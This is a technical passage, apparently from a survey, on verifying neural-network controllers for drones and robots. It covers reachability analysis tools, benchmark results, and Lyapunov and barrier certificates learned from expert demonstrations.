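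For a deep network, CROWN works backward from the output, replacing each layer with linear bounds until the expression depends only on the network's input. The sign of each coefficient determines whether CROWN uses the upper or lower bound. The same procedure can include the dynamics, since products, sines and many other operations also have linear bounds. One pass takes about as long as computing a gradient.

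Setting α = 1 in the example changes the upper bound to 0.25x + 0.25, which never exceeds 0.5, the exact answer. The "alpha" in alpha-beta-CROWN refers to a search for good slopes by gradient descent. In larger networks, even the best slopes often leave a gap between the bound and the exact answer.

### Branch and bound

Splitting the set of states can close the gap. Between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) is x and ReLU(−x) is 0, so neither neuron needs an approximation, and the next state lies between 0 and 0.5. The other half gives −0.5 to 0, and the two halves together give the exact range. Splitting also tightens the bounds from intervals, but much less. Two halves give −1 to 1, and 20 equal pieces still give −0.55 to 0.55.

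Branch and bound automates this. The program bounds a region, sets it aside if the proof succeeds, and otherwise splits it and tries again on the pieces. Meanwhile it searches for a state that violates the claim. It can split the set of states, or split on a neuron and treat positive and negative inputs to that neuron as separate cases. The "beta" refers to extra multipliers that let the linear bounds use information from a neuron split.

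The number of pieces grows quickly with the number of state variables. Halving the range of all twelve quadrotor variables makes 4,096 pieces, and halving each range again makes almost 17 million. A program therefore has to choose carefully which variable to split, and one common rule picks the variable with the largest product of its range and its slope in the linear bound. Li and colleagues report that a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once. If time runs out before every piece is proved, the result is again inconclusive.

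### Errors that build up over many steps

The simplest way to continue beyond one step is to enclose the new states in a box, with one range for each variable, and start the next step from the whole box. Suppose the closed loop rotates a square set of states by 45 degrees at each step. The box around the rotated square is about 1.4 times as wide as the original square. After eight steps the true set is back where it began, but the box is 16 times as wide as the original square.

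Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, reduce this growth with CLIPPER, which links copies of the network and the dynamics, one for each time step, into a single formula. CLIPPER computes boxes first, and where a box fails the check, it computes a tighter bound as a linear function of the initial state and the disturbances. This preserves correlations between variables and between steps. CLIPPER can also split the set of states partway through a run. In two comparisons with equal numbers of pieces, this made the final set 1.4 and 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the initial set did.

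On the benchmarks tested, CLIPPER never split a neuron, because most of the excess came from the dynamics. For a car-like robot with a 500-neuron controller, only seven neurons had inputs of uncertain sign in the first pass. With controllers this small, the vehicle's equations can be harder to bound than the network.

Other tools use curved sets, which fit better than boxes. A Taylor model is a polynomial with a guaranteed error interval. For example, sin x differs from x − x³/6 by less than 0.009 when x is between −1 and 1. A polynomial zonotope describes a set of states by polynomials in shared parameters, each between −1 and 1. An ordinary zonotope has only the linear terms. With one parameter a, the points (a, a²) form a curve that no box or polygon can represent exactly. Because both coordinates depend on the same a, the description preserves how they vary together.

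Taylor polynomials are accurate near the point where they are computed, but they can be very inaccurate over wide sets. Xie and Alanwar demonstrate this with the function 1/(1 + 25x²) between −1 and 1. A tenth-degree Taylor enclosure is about 30 million times as wide as the true range, and a higher degree makes it worse. A Chebyshev polynomial of the same degree, fitted to the whole interval, gives an enclosure 1.3 times as wide as the true range. A similar problem arises when a controller switches sharply but smoothly between two modes. An inconclusive result may therefore come from the choice of polynomial rather than a fault in the controller.

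### Working backward from failure

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which SAFE-GIL used to choose its disturbances, starts from the failure set and finds all the states that lead to it. Let l(x) be zero or negative at failure, as before, and let V_k(x) be the smallest value of l that the robot can encounter in the next k steps from x. Then V_0(x) = l(x), and

V_{k+1}(x) = min( l(x), min over d of V_k(f(x, π(x), d)) ),

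where d is a disturbance from a permitted set. If V_k(x) is positive, the robot is safe for k steps from x under every permitted disturbance.

In the line-following example, the unstable copy B follows x(t+1) = 1.05x(t) + 0.02. If there is a wall 1.2 m to one side of the line, the robot will hit it within one step when x is at least 1.12 m, within ten steps when x is at least 0.58 m, and within twenty steps when x is at least 0.20 m. The dangerous region, meaning the states that lead to a crash, includes the line itself at 29 steps, even though copy B's command there is wrong by only 0.02.

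SAFE-GIL's version assumes that the robot steers as well as possible, so it finds the states from which no controller could guarantee avoiding failure. The formula here fixes the learned controller π and finds the states from which that controller may fail. A state can therefore be safe under SAFE-GIL's calculation but unsafe under this one.

Working backward finds every dangerous starting state, whereas a forward calculation covers only the chosen set of starting states. But the usual backward method stores V on a grid, and with just 20 points per variable, a twelve-variable quadrotor needs about 4 × 10^15 values, or about 33 petabytes of memory at eight bytes each.

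For networks with ReLU neurons, *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) avoids the grid by computing backward sets as polyhedra and combining them with forward sets. When there are disturbances, the method has to distinguish states that *may* reach a set from states that *must* reach it. To prove that the robot avoids failure, the computed set has to contain every state that may fail, and the starting states must lie outside it. To prove that the robot reaches its goal, the computed set may contain only states that must reach the goal, and the starting states must lie inside it.

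### The quadrotor in the 2026 competition

In the 2026 competition, Sasaki and colleagues ran four tools on the same hardware. Three of them reported results on the five-second quadrotor benchmark, in which the altitude has to settle within 6 cm of one metre. The starts in the table are limits on each position coordinate and velocity:

| Tool | Method | Starts | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
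| CORA | Polynomial zonotopes | Within 0.4 | Proved | 33 s |
| CROWN-Reach | Linear bounds for the network, Taylor models for the vehicle | Within 0.4, in 1,024 pieces | Proved | 3,466 s |
| JuliaReach | Zonotopes for the network, Taylor models for the vehicle | Within 0.4 | Inconclusive | 10 s |
| JuliaReach | As above | Within 0.004 | Proved | 10 s |

The smaller set that JuliaReach could handle is a hundred times narrower than the full set in each of six directions. Covering the full set would take 10^12 pieces of that size, which at ten seconds each is about 300,000 years of computing.

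No tool was best on every problem. On a double pendulum with a behaviour-cloned controller, CORA was inconclusive, while CROWN-Reach found a proof with 225 pieces in 67 seconds and JuliaReach found one with 72 pieces in 14 minutes. An inconclusive result is therefore a reason to try a second tool before blaming the controller.

Reachability tools can also prove that a controller fails. Three tools refuted the claim about the behaviour-cloned airplane controller in under seven seconds each. JuliaReach found a trajectory in which the airplane drifted too far sideways within seven control periods, or 0.7 s. It also enclosed this trajectory in a validated reachable set, so numerical error in a simulation cannot explain the violation. However, the specification left the controller very little margin, because some permitted starting states already have all three angles at their limit.

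The competition keeps its networks below about a thousand neurons, but the number of control steps also makes verification difficult. The cart-pole benchmark, a pole balanced on a moving cart, runs for ten seconds with a command every 0.02 s, or 500 control steps, compared with 50 for the quadrotor benchmark. CORA proved the cart-pole specification only after every range of starting values was shrunk to 40 percent of its original size. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the frequent control steps make the enclosures grow. A quadrotor's inner attitude loop, which updates 1,000 times a second, would need 5,000 steps to cover the quadrotor benchmark's five seconds of flight.

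The way a network is trained can make proofs about it much easier. In one comparison, two networks of the same size steered a simulated robot around an obstacle. One was trained by ordinary trial and error, and the other was trained on whole sets of states. The verification tool CORA took 412 seconds for the first network and 2.3 seconds for the second. Another tool, JuliaReach, could complete the proof only for the second. Behaviour cloning does not favour networks that are easy to verify.

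The tools are improving slowly. The 2026 competition reused the 2025 benchmarks, and the lists of proved, refuted and inconclusive problems hardly changed, although JuliaReach ran several times faster on some problems.

### The same controller with a different model of time

In September 2026, Akinwande and colleagues compared six tools, including CLIPPER, CORA and CROWN-Reach, on many of the same benchmarks. None could certify the quadrotor. Four gave inconclusive results, and the other two do not support the network's sigmoid neurons. The claim was weaker than the one in the competition, because it required the altitude to be inside the band at only one step.

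These results do not contradict the competition's. In the competition, the vehicle moves continuously while the network's command stays constant for 0.1 s. Akinwande and colleagues used forward Euler integration, which replaces this motion with

x(k+1) = x(k) + 0.1 · (rate of change of x at step k).

The Euler method treats the rate of change as constant during each 0.1 s step, so it describes a slightly different vehicle. A drone that accelerates from rest at 1 m/s² for one second travels 50 cm, but in the Euler version it travels only 45 cm. This 5 cm difference is almost as large as the problem's 6 cm tolerance.

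Euler steps also weaken damping. An undamped oscillation with a period of 2.1 s keeps a constant amplitude in continuous time, but with Euler steps of 0.1 s it grows more than eightfold in five seconds. A controller that settles the continuous vehicle may therefore settle the Euler version more slowly, or not at all. This would let the enclosures grow more and may explain why CORA and CROWN-Reach proved only the continuous version. The change of model also required different settings in CORA and changes to CROWN-Reach's source code, so damping may not be the whole explanation.

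On two other benchmarks, changing the model of time changed whether the specification holds at all:

| Benchmark | Continuous motion, command held between updates | Euler steps |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, behaviour-cloned controller | Three tools proved the claim | Sampling found a violation |
| Cart with a rotating weight, controller with a tanh output | Three tools proved the claim | Some sampled runs missed the target at every step |
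| Quadrotor | Two tools proved the claim | Sampling found no violation, but no tool found a proof |

The competition's version is closer to a real drone, whose digital controller holds each command until the next update. But a discrete-time analysis can be more faithful than Euler steps. *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (2026) treats a continuous system as discrete by using its reachable sets at the moments when the command changes. Xie and Alanwar use a fourth-order Runge–Kutta step, whose error per step shrinks with the fifth power of the step length. They say their proofs are about this discrete map. To cover the real motion, an analyst would have to enclose the integration error and the states between steps. A drone flying at 5 m/s moves half a metre in 0.1 s, so it could hit a thin branch between two positions that are both safe.

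### A network that copies model predictive control

In *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) analyse a network that copies an MPC expert, which steers a quadrotor towards the origin while avoiding two spherical obstacles. The network has two hidden layers of 32 neurons each. They compute reachable sets over ten steps of 0.1 s.

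The vehicle model has six state variables, three for position and three for velocity. The network outputs a thrust and the tangents of two tilt angles, and the model assumes that the vehicle reaches the commanded tilt instantly. This makes the dynamics linear, so all the nonlinearity is in the network.

Entesari and Fazlyab approximate the whole network at once, where CROWN bounds one neuron at a time. If f is the output to be bounded, x_c the centre of a piece and δ the distance vector from it, then

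f(x_c + δ) ≤ f(x_c) + ∇f(x_c)·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + (L_H/6)‖δ‖³.

Here ∇f is the gradient, H is the matrix of second derivatives at x_c, and L_H limits how fast H can change. Halving the size of a piece makes the last term, which bounds the error, eight times smaller. In an earlier method that uses only the gradient, the same halving makes the error term four times smaller.

With a tolerance of 0.01, the new bound needed about 120,000 pieces and 109 seconds, while the earlier method needed 908,000 pieces and 320 seconds. With a tolerance of 0.001, the new bound needed 435,000 pieces instead of 1.6 million, but the run times were almost the same (531 and 555 seconds) because each piece took longer with the new bound.

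These calculations cover one second of flight with a very small network. They also leave out the attitude dynamics, which make a bare quadrotor unstable. If a conventional inner loop controls the attitude, a safety argument based on this model needs a bound on how far the actual tilt lags behind the commanded tilt. Without that bound, the drone could leave the computed sets and pass closer to an obstacle than predicted.

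The expert may need its own proof. *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* applies reachability analysis to controllers that compute commands by optimisation. One example is a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. It has six state variables and receives ten commands a second for five seconds. The conditions that define the best command are hard to bound because they multiply trigonometric functions by predicted states.

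### A glider with realistic aerodynamics

The seed-like glider in *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* has a controller of only 11 neurons, but the glider's equations contain far more nonlinear terms than those of any competition benchmark. CORA needs the first and second derivatives of these equations, which had more terms than its programming environment supports. The researchers restricted the pitch angle and simplified the definition of the angle of attack to make the calculation possible.

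Even then, the reachable set from any reasonably large set of starting states tended to grow exponentially after relatively few steps. To avoid this, the researchers divided the starting states into smaller sets, analysed each separately and combined the results. The proofs apply to the simplified equations, so a claim about the original model would also need a bound on the effect of the simplifications.

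The researchers had hoped to prove that, after some initial time, the glider stays within a fixed distance of its sloping target line forever. Neither tool could prove this, because CORA handles only finite horizons and Marabou, a neural network verifier, cannot handle differential equations. They therefore used CORA for the closed loop over a limited time and Marabou for properties of the network alone.

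One property was a limit on the network's Lipschitz constant, the L in the bounds on drift. A verified value of L makes those bounds more trustworthy, but does not show where the glider will go. The researchers found that training for robustness improved the controller's performance, but judged the benefits "limited in scope and usefulness", partly because of both tools' limitations.

### What a proof leaves open

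Even a small error in the model can undermine a reachability proof. If the real quadrotor is 5 percent heavier than the benchmark's, the thrust that keeps the model hovering would let the real one accelerate downwards at about 0.47 m/s². The network has no memory, so it cannot gradually increase thrust while an error persists, as the integral part of a PID controller does, and the quadrotor would settle below the intended altitude. To keep this drop within 6 cm, the network would have to add almost 8 m/s² of upward acceleration for every metre the quadrotor sinks.

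An analyst can cover such differences by adding a bounded disturbance to the model, but this makes the enclosures larger. If a disturbance of up to 0.1 is added at each step of the two-neuron example, the true state can settle anywhere within 0.2 of zero. The linear bounds with α = 0.5 settle at 0.4, and the intervals still grow without limit. Someone also has to justify the size of the disturbance with measurements from the real robot.

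The proofs above also assume that the controller receives the true state. In the two-neuron example, an error e in the measured state changes the next state by 0.5e, so an error of up to 0.2 has the same effect as the disturbance of 0.1. A proof can include such an error if it has a guaranteed limit. The typical error of FalconGym's position estimate is several times the 6 cm tolerance of the quadrotor benchmark. For a controller that acts directly on camera images, the proof also needs a model of the images.

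Delay can make an otherwise excellent controller fail. With the command u = −2x, the robot in the example would reach zero in one step. Suppose the command arrives one step late, so that x(t+1) = x(t) − x(t−1). If the robot has been waiting at x = 1, its next states are 0, −1, −1, 0, 1 and 1, repeating forever. To include the delay in a proof, the analyst has to add old measurements or commands not yet applied to the state, which increases the number of variables.

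The proof covers only the chosen starts and horizon. The two-neuron proof extended to all time because its set after one step lay inside the set of starts. The benchmark quadrotor's reachable set cannot stay inside its set of starts in this way, because its target altitude lies outside that set. A second five-second proof, starting from the states reached by the first, could extend the claim to ten seconds. It would have to cover every tilt and body rate the drone might have after five seconds, whereas the first proof started with all of them at exactly zero. Each further extension starts from a computed set that may already be too large, so a claim about unlimited flight usually needs a certificate.

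## Certificates of stability and safety

Reachability analysis gets harder as the time horizon grows, but a certificate does not depend on a horizon because its inequality limits how one function of the state can change in any single step.

### Lyapunov functions

Suppose a robot's distance x from its line grows by a fifth at every step unless the controller acts. The learned controller has one neuron and commands u = −0.7 tanh(x), where tanh is an S-shaped function that is close to x near zero and always stays between −1 and 1. The closed loop is

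x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) − 0.7 tanh(x(t)).

Near the line, each step roughly halves x. Further out, the controller can push the robot back by at most 0.7 m a step, and beyond about 3.49 m the robot drifts away by more than that each step.

A Lyapunov function V is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else, and it satisfies

V(x(t+1)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x(t))

for some κ between 0 and 1. Take V(x) = x². From x = 3 the robot moves to 2.90, so V falls from 9 to 8.43, or by 6.3 percent. Closer to the line it falls faster. The inequality therefore holds with κ = 0.06 wherever V ≤ 9. A run that starts within 3 m of the line can never get further than 3 m away, because V would have to rise. V also loses at least 6 percent at every step, so the robot converges to the line.

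The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the robot converges. Here it extends to about 3.49 m on either side of the line, and the certificate proves convergence from up to 3 m. If gusts move the robot by up to 9 cm a step, a robot 3 m from the line will be at most 2.99 m away after the next step. It therefore still cannot leave the certified region, although it may no longer settle exactly on the line.

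With several state variables, a common choice is V(x) = xᵀPx, where P is a matrix of constants. The regions where V is below a given value are then ellipsoids. For a bare quadrotor, V has to include tilt and body rates as well as position, because a drone in the right place may still be about to roll over.

### Barrier functions

A barrier function h is zero or positive in the region to be certified and negative at every failure state. The robot may approach the edge of the region, but only ever more slowly:

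h(x(t+1)) ≥ (1 − α)h(x(t)), or in continuous time dh/dt ≥ −αh.

For example, a drone flies towards a wall at a commanded speed v and must stay at least 0.5 m away. If d is its distance from the wall in metres, we can use h = d − 0.5. Then dh/dt = −v, and the condition becomes v ≤ αh. With α = 1 per second, the drone may fly at up to 2 m/s when it is 2.5 m from the wall, but only up to 0.1 m/s when it is 0.6 m away. The condition does not require the drone to settle anywhere, which is the main difference from a Lyapunov function.

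This simple barrier works only if the drone can change speed instantly. If it can brake at no more than 5 m/s², then at 5 m/s it needs 2.5 m to stop. At 0.6 m from the wall and 5 m/s, h is still positive but a crash is unavoidable. A valid barrier has to subtract the braking distance:

h = d − 0.5 − v²/10

while the drone is moving towards the wall. A real quadrotor needs even more room, because it has to tilt back before it can brake. Failure states are often easy to describe, but a barrier also has to exclude every state from which failure is inevitable, and that depends on the dynamics.

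For a learned controller π, the inequality must hold under the commands that π gives. For a *control* barrier function, it is enough that at every state in the region *some* available command satisfies the inequality. This proves that the robot can stay safe, but π may still crash it unless a safety filter corrects its commands.

### Training a controller together with its certificate

A learner that knows the dynamics can avoid the lower bounds on drift by rejecting controllers that fail to stabilise the robot. *Imitation Learning with Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Yin, Seiler and colleagues, 2020) builds this test into training for robots with linear dynamics, x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t).

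For a fixed network with tanh neurons, the test works as follows:

1. Choose a range of allowed states and calculate, layer by layer, the range of inputs v that each neuron can receive.
2. Bound each neuron's output w between two lines through the origin. For inputs between −v̄ and v̄, the upper line has slope 1 and the lower line has slope s = tanh(v̄)/v̄. As a quadratic constraint, this is (w − sv)(v − w) ≥ 0.
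3. Search for a matrix P and a non-negative weight λ for each neuron such that V(x(t+1)) − V(x(t)) + Σ λ(w − sv)(v − w) is negative for all states and neuron outputs that are not all zero.
4. Require the ellipsoid V ≤ 1 to lie inside the range of allowed states.

The sum in step 3 is never negative for the real network, so V itself must decrease. Every term is quadratic, so the condition requires a certain matrix to be negative definite. Solving such a matrix inequality is a convex problem that standard solvers handle reliably.

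In the one-neuron example, inputs between −3 and 3 give s = 0.33. The next state then lies between 0.5x and 0.97x, so V decreases in every case. With lines that hold for every possible input, s would be zero. The proof would have to allow for a command of zero and a next state of 1.2x, so it would fail.

Finding the network's weights together with the certificate is harder, because the condition is no longer convex. Yin and colleagues rescale the neurons and change variables to get a convex condition on a transformed version of the network. Training then alternates between the network and the certificate. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to imitate the expert and to match the certified version. With the weights fixed, a solver finds a new certified version with a large ellipsoid. The algorithm then updates the penalty on the remaining mismatch and repeats these steps until the mismatch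 is small enough.

The training objective is

η₁ × imitation error − η₂ × log det(P⁻¹),

where the second term rewards a larger ellipsoid. Raising η₂ gives a larger proved region and a less faithful copy. Yin and colleagues measured this trade-off in a simulated lane-keeping task with four state variables, an MPC expert and a network with two layers of ten neurons. When they raised η₂ from 100 to 500, the determinant grew from 543 to 663. The volume of an ellipsoid grows with the square root of this determinant, so the proved region became about 10 percent larger. The car's simulated path and steering moved further from the expert's. Both networks were more than 30 times faster to run than the expert.

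In a second example, the expert was a linear feedback rule for the pitching motion of a small-scale airliner. Both learned controllers had larger proved regions than the expert, and again the one with the larger region fitted the data less well. The certificate doesn't measure how closely a controller matches the expert, so a poor copy can have a larger proved region than a good one.

The third example is an inverted pendulum with a linear model. The allowed angles extend to 2.5 radians, or 143 degrees from upright. At that angle the model's gravity term is about four times too large, because it uses 2.5 where the true equation uses sin 2.5 = 0.6. The proof covers the linear pendulum over this range, but a claim about a real pendulum would need a bound on the difference between the two. Yin and colleagues do not account for model errors, though they note that the method could include limited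 kinds.

Training also stopped before the network exactly matched its certified version. The remaining mismatch was 0.17 for the pendulum, and 0.14 and 0.08 for the two lane-keeping networks. An analyst should therefore repeat the four-step test with the final weights, which is again a convex problem.

The method suits only small networks. The number of unknowns grows roughly with the square of the number of neurons, and the solving time grows with the cube of the number of unknowns, so doubling the neurons makes solving take about 64 times as long. The lane-keeping network has about 500 unknowns. The 192-neuron network of the competition's quadrotor would have about 40,000 and, by the same rule, need roughly half a million times as much computing. Yin and colleagues also set all the constant terms in the network to zero to keep the target state an equilibrium. With tanh neurons, such a network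 always produces mirror-image commands for mirror-image states, so it could not learn to pass every obstacle on the left.

### Learning a barrier from safe demonstrations

A barrier for a real vehicle is hard to write down, but expert demonstrations provide evidence about it, because the expert stayed safe in every recorded state and each state is paired with a command that kept the vehicle safe. In *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020) formulate finding a barrier from this evidence as an optimisation problem, assuming known dynamics of the form dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u.

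They draw a small ball around each demonstrated state. The union of these balls is the region the data cover, and it must contain no failure states. Around this region they add a thin layer and sample points in it, which requires no expert. They then look for the smoothest function h that satisfies three conditions:

- h is at least some positive margin at the demonstrated states, except those close to the layer
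- h is below some negative margin at the sampled points in the layer
- at each demonstrated state xᵢ with expert command uᵢ, ∇h(xᵢ)·(f(xᵢ) + g(xᵢ)uᵢ) + αh(xᵢ) ≥ γ.

The last expression is the earlier barrier condition with a margin γ, because ∇h·(f + gu) is the rate at which h changes as the robot moves. Demonstrated states close to the layer are exempt from the positive margin because h would otherwise have to fall very steeply from positive to negative.

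Robey and colleagues label the layer unsafe only because the expert never went there, though it may be safe. As a result, the certified region can never be larger than the region the data cover. In their two-variable example, the expert moved in circles, and the learned safe region is a ring with an inner radius of about 0.23 and an outer radius of 0.4. The empty middle of the ring is just as safe. They point out that a robot starting there would have to cross the ring to reach danger, so the middle need not be labelled unsafe.

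The third condition is easiest to satisfy when the expert's command moves the robot firmly away from the edge of the region. Robey and colleagues therefore recommend demonstrations of how to get out of danger, the kind of data that SAFE-GIL collects.

### How many samples a proof needs

These conditions apply only at the samples, but a certificate has to hold between them too. Let q(x) be the quantity that must not be negative, and suppose that q ≥ γ at a sample xᵢ. If q has Lipschitz constant L, so that it changes by at most L per unit of distance, then

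q(x) ≥ γ − L‖x − xᵢ‖,

which is at least zero within a distance γ/L of the sample. If balls of this radius around the samples cover the region, q is non-negative everywhere in it.

A barrier can satisfy its inequality at every sample and still be invalid because it violates the inequality between samples. If the inequality requires q ≥ 0, and q has Lipschitz constant L = 2 and equals 0.05 at samples spaced 0.2 apart on a line, then q could fall to −0.15 halfway between two samples. With the same margin and L, a proof would need samples no more than 0.05 apart.

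In the ring example, every point of the region was within about 0.0167 of a demonstrated state, and the margin on the barrier condition was 0.01, so L could be at most 0.6. L depends on the h that training finds, so Robey and colleagues trained first, then calculated L and checked the conditions, which held. They calculated L from the gradients at the samples, but the theorem requires the steepest slope anywhere in each ball, so strictly this check leaves a small gap.

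The number of samples needed to cover a region of states grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With ten grid points per axis, a system with two state variables needs 100 samples, and a quadrotor, which has twelve, needs 10¹². Recording them at 100 commands a second would take about 317 years of flight. Demonstrations concentrate on the states that matter for a task, which makes the region smaller, but a drone that has to recover from gusts still visits a wide range of tilts and speeds.

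For larger problems, Robey and colleagues represent h by a neural network and replace the strict conditions with penalties, so training can end with some conditions violated even at the samples. They tried this on two simulated aircraft that had to stay at least 0.5 apart, a problem with six state variables. They trained one barrier on 400 runs of a computed expert and another on runs by people playing a browser game. For every starting state tested, both barriers steered the aircraft apart. They did not verify the density conditions here, so the only evidence for these barriers is the successful simulations.

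### Allowing for errors in the model and the measurements

Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*, add terms to the barrier condition that allow for an imperfect model and an imperfect estimate of the state. In the wall example, suppose that wind can add up to 0.3 m/s to the drone's speed and that the measured distance can be wrong by 0.1 m. With α = 1 per second and ĥ as the measured value of h, the condition changes from v ≤ h to

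v ≤ (ĥ − 0.1) − 0.3.

At a measured distance of 2.5 m, the speed limit drops from 2 to 1.6 m/s, and at 0.9 m the drone may not approach at all. The general condition subtracts the model error multiplied by the slope of h, and the measurement error multiplied by the Lipschitz constant of the whole expression. A steep barrier therefore increases the amount subtracted for both kinds of error.

Lindemann and colleagues also replace the surrounding layer, which is hard to sample in high dimensions, by relabelling demonstrated states at the edge of the data as unsafe. A state counts as an edge state if few other states have it among their nearest neighbours. In the experiments, they used the 200 nearest neighbours and set the threshold to relabel 40 percent of the expert's safe states as unsafe.

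They tested the method in CARLA, a driving simulator. The car had to stay in its lane. A standard PID controller served as the expert, and a separate built-in controller managed the speed. The training data came from a left turn on one course. The barrier was a network with layers of 32 and 16 neurons, and its four inputs were the speed, an internal value of the speed controller, the distance from the lane's reference path and the heading error. At each moment the car used the smallest steering command that satisfied the barrier condition.

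When the exact state was known, the car mostly stayed about as close to the reference path as the expert did. On a course that was not in the training data, one run ended in a collision. In a second version, a network used a dashboard camera to estimate the car's distance from the reference path, while the other values remained exact. The car then strayed further from the path than the expert, which still had the exact state.

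If the barrier had been valid and the assumed error limits correct, no run that started inside its safe region could have left it. So either the barrier was invalid, an error exceeded its limit, or the car started outside the region. Lindemann and colleagues set the limits on the model and camera errors to 0.1 and chose round values for the Lipschitz constants in the camera version. Their algorithm requires the validity conditions to hold only "satisfactorily", because meeting all of them may be impossible in practice.

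### Where unsafe examples come from

States that the expert never visited should not all be labelled unsafe, because some may simply be missing from the data. Comparing the expert's path with that of a second controller that ignores safety provides better evidence. If the second controller would have flown through a place that the expert went around, that place is probably unsafe.

Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, use this idea. They start with a reference controller that heads for the goal without regard to safety, a model of the dynamics, and safe demonstrations of the same task. Training proceeds in rounds:

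1. Run the reference controller, but change any command that would lead to a state currently labelled unsafe.
2. Train a classifier to tell the states in these runs from the states the expert visited.
3. Use the classifier as the new definition of unsafe, and repeat.

After the last round, the classifier labels states from fresh runs of the reference controller, and the barrier is trained on them. Yang and Sibai cite a proof by Qadri and colleagues that an ideal version of this procedure finds every state a barrier has to exclude, namely the failure states and those from which failure is unavoidable.

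They compared the resulting barriers with ones trained by the method of Lindemann and colleagues, and with ones trained on the true labels. Each barrier corrected the reference controller's commands in simulation. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a collision or another failure:

| Task | Edge states as unsafe | Inverse constraint learning | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, round obstacle | 0 | 0 | 0 |
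| Car at fixed speed, square obstacle | 69.3 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| Inverted pendulum | 5.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane, near the ground | 75.0 | 17.1 | 1.5 |

Both methods scored zero for the point robot, but the robot reached its goal in only 10 percent of runs with edge states as unsafe examples, compared with 81 percent with inverse constraint learning. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the older one does not use a reference controller.

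In the most relevant test, a quadrotor started about 2 m above the ground, tilted by about 72 degrees, and had to recover and climb. Retraining the barrier in every round took about 25 percent longer, but it gave better labels and reduced the failure rate from 17.1 to 9.3 percent. That is still six times the failure rate with true labels.

The method also labels a place unsafe if the expert avoided it for another reason, such as habit. This makes the barrier too cautious, which is usually the less harmful mistake. The results are sensitive to the classifier threshold that separates safe from unsafe, which Yang and Sibai set between 0.3 and 0.6 depending on the task.

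*Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) uses adversarial imitation, in which a classifier is trained to tell the learner's runs from the expert's while the learner is trained to make them indistinguishable. The method requires the classifier to take the form of the discrete barrier condition, h(next state) − h(state) + α(h(state)), and treats all the expert's states as safe and all the learner's as unsafe. It needs neither a reference controller nor the expert's commands.

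That assumption is crude, and it gets worse as the learner improves and visits more of the same states as the expert. It still worked well in their tests. They trained in simulation with randomly placed obstacles, then ran a real robot five times in each of four new layouts:

| Method | Collisions | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy, ordinary classifier | 10 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Learned policy, barrier classifier | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
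| Planner, ordinary classifier | 6 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Planner, barrier classifier | 0 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

The planner's result is more convincing, because a robot that almost never reaches its goal may avoid collisions just by staying away from the obstacles. The planner with the barrier never hit an obstacle, even though it passed closer to them on average than the planner without it (0.19 m compared with 0.34 m). As with the Crazyflie flights, no collisions in 20 runs is compatible with a true collision rate of up to 14 percent.

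In both studies, the barriers are functions fitted to labelled states, and the evidence for them is a count of failures. They may well be useful, but nobody has proved that their inequalities hold throughout a region, so they support at most a probabilistic claim.

### Checking a learned certificate

A fitted function can still serve as a proof if a check after training confirms that its inequality holds. The check uses only the final V or h, the controller and the dynamics, so it doesn't matter how training found the function. Li and colleagues explain how to do this check with alpha-beta-CROWN, using the same linear bounds and splitting as in reachability analysis.

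The verifier works on boxes, while the region V < ρ usually has a curved edge. Requiring V to decrease everywhere in a surrounding box B would be too strict, because the corners may lie outside the region of attraction. The criterion therefore exempts states outside the curved region. For every x in B, with g(x) as the next state, at least one of these must hold:

- V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), and g(x) is in B
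- V(x) ≥ ρ.

In the one-neuron example, suppose B is the range from −4 to 4 and ρ = 9. At x = 3.8 the robot moves outward to 3.86, so V does not decrease there, but the state is exempt because V(3.8) is above 9. All states with V below 9 satisfy the first condition, so the check succeeds.

For a barrier h and a fixed controller π in continuous time, the verifier checks that every state x in the box either has h(x) < 0 or satisfies ∇h·f(x, π(x)) + αh(x) ≥ 0. The region where h ≥ 0 must lie inside the box. A separate check must confirm that h is negative at every failure state. Otherwise, the region in which the robot is proven to stay may include failure states, such as collisions with a wall.

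The barrier check needs bounds on the gradient of the barrier function h. In 2020, Robey and colleagues knew of no general way, apart from sampling, to bound how fast a neural network's gradient changes. Alpha-beta-CROWN represents the gradient calculation as additional operations and bounds them in the same way as the others. It also splits the region only where the bounds are inconclusive, whereas a sampling proof needs points throughout the region.

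Before it computes any bounds, the program searches for a counterexample, a state where the inequality fails. It starts from many states at once and follows the gradient towards larger violations.

With ρ = 16 in the one-neuron example, the search would find x = 3.8, and a robot that starts there does drift away. But a counterexample often refutes only the certificate, not the controller. If V is the squared distance to the target and ignores velocity, a drone that starts out moving away from the target violates the inequality, even if the controller soon brings it back. The analyst can then try a smaller ρ, or add the counterexample to the training data, retrain the certificate and perhaps the controller, and check again. Li and colleagues call such loops counterexample-guided synthesis.

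V and its change are both zero at the target, so approximate bounds cannot verify that V decreases close to it. Li and colleagues therefore allow a tiny tolerance or, in continuous time, exclude a small region around the target. They can then prove that the robot enters this small region and stays there, which is enough for most safety claims.

The same approach can check contraction, the property that neighbouring runs converge. A successful check would establish the stability of the *learned* loop, which several bounds on drift have to assume. The check compares a state x with a nearby state x + δ, so it has twice as many variables, or 24 for a twelve-state quadrotor.

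System size remains the main obstacle. The tutorial's worked stability example, a Van der Pol oscillator, has only two state variables. The certified quadrotor described earlier has ten, but its controller was trained together with its certificate. For a behaviour-cloned controller, a check may fail only because nobody has found the right V.

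## Controllers that act on camera images

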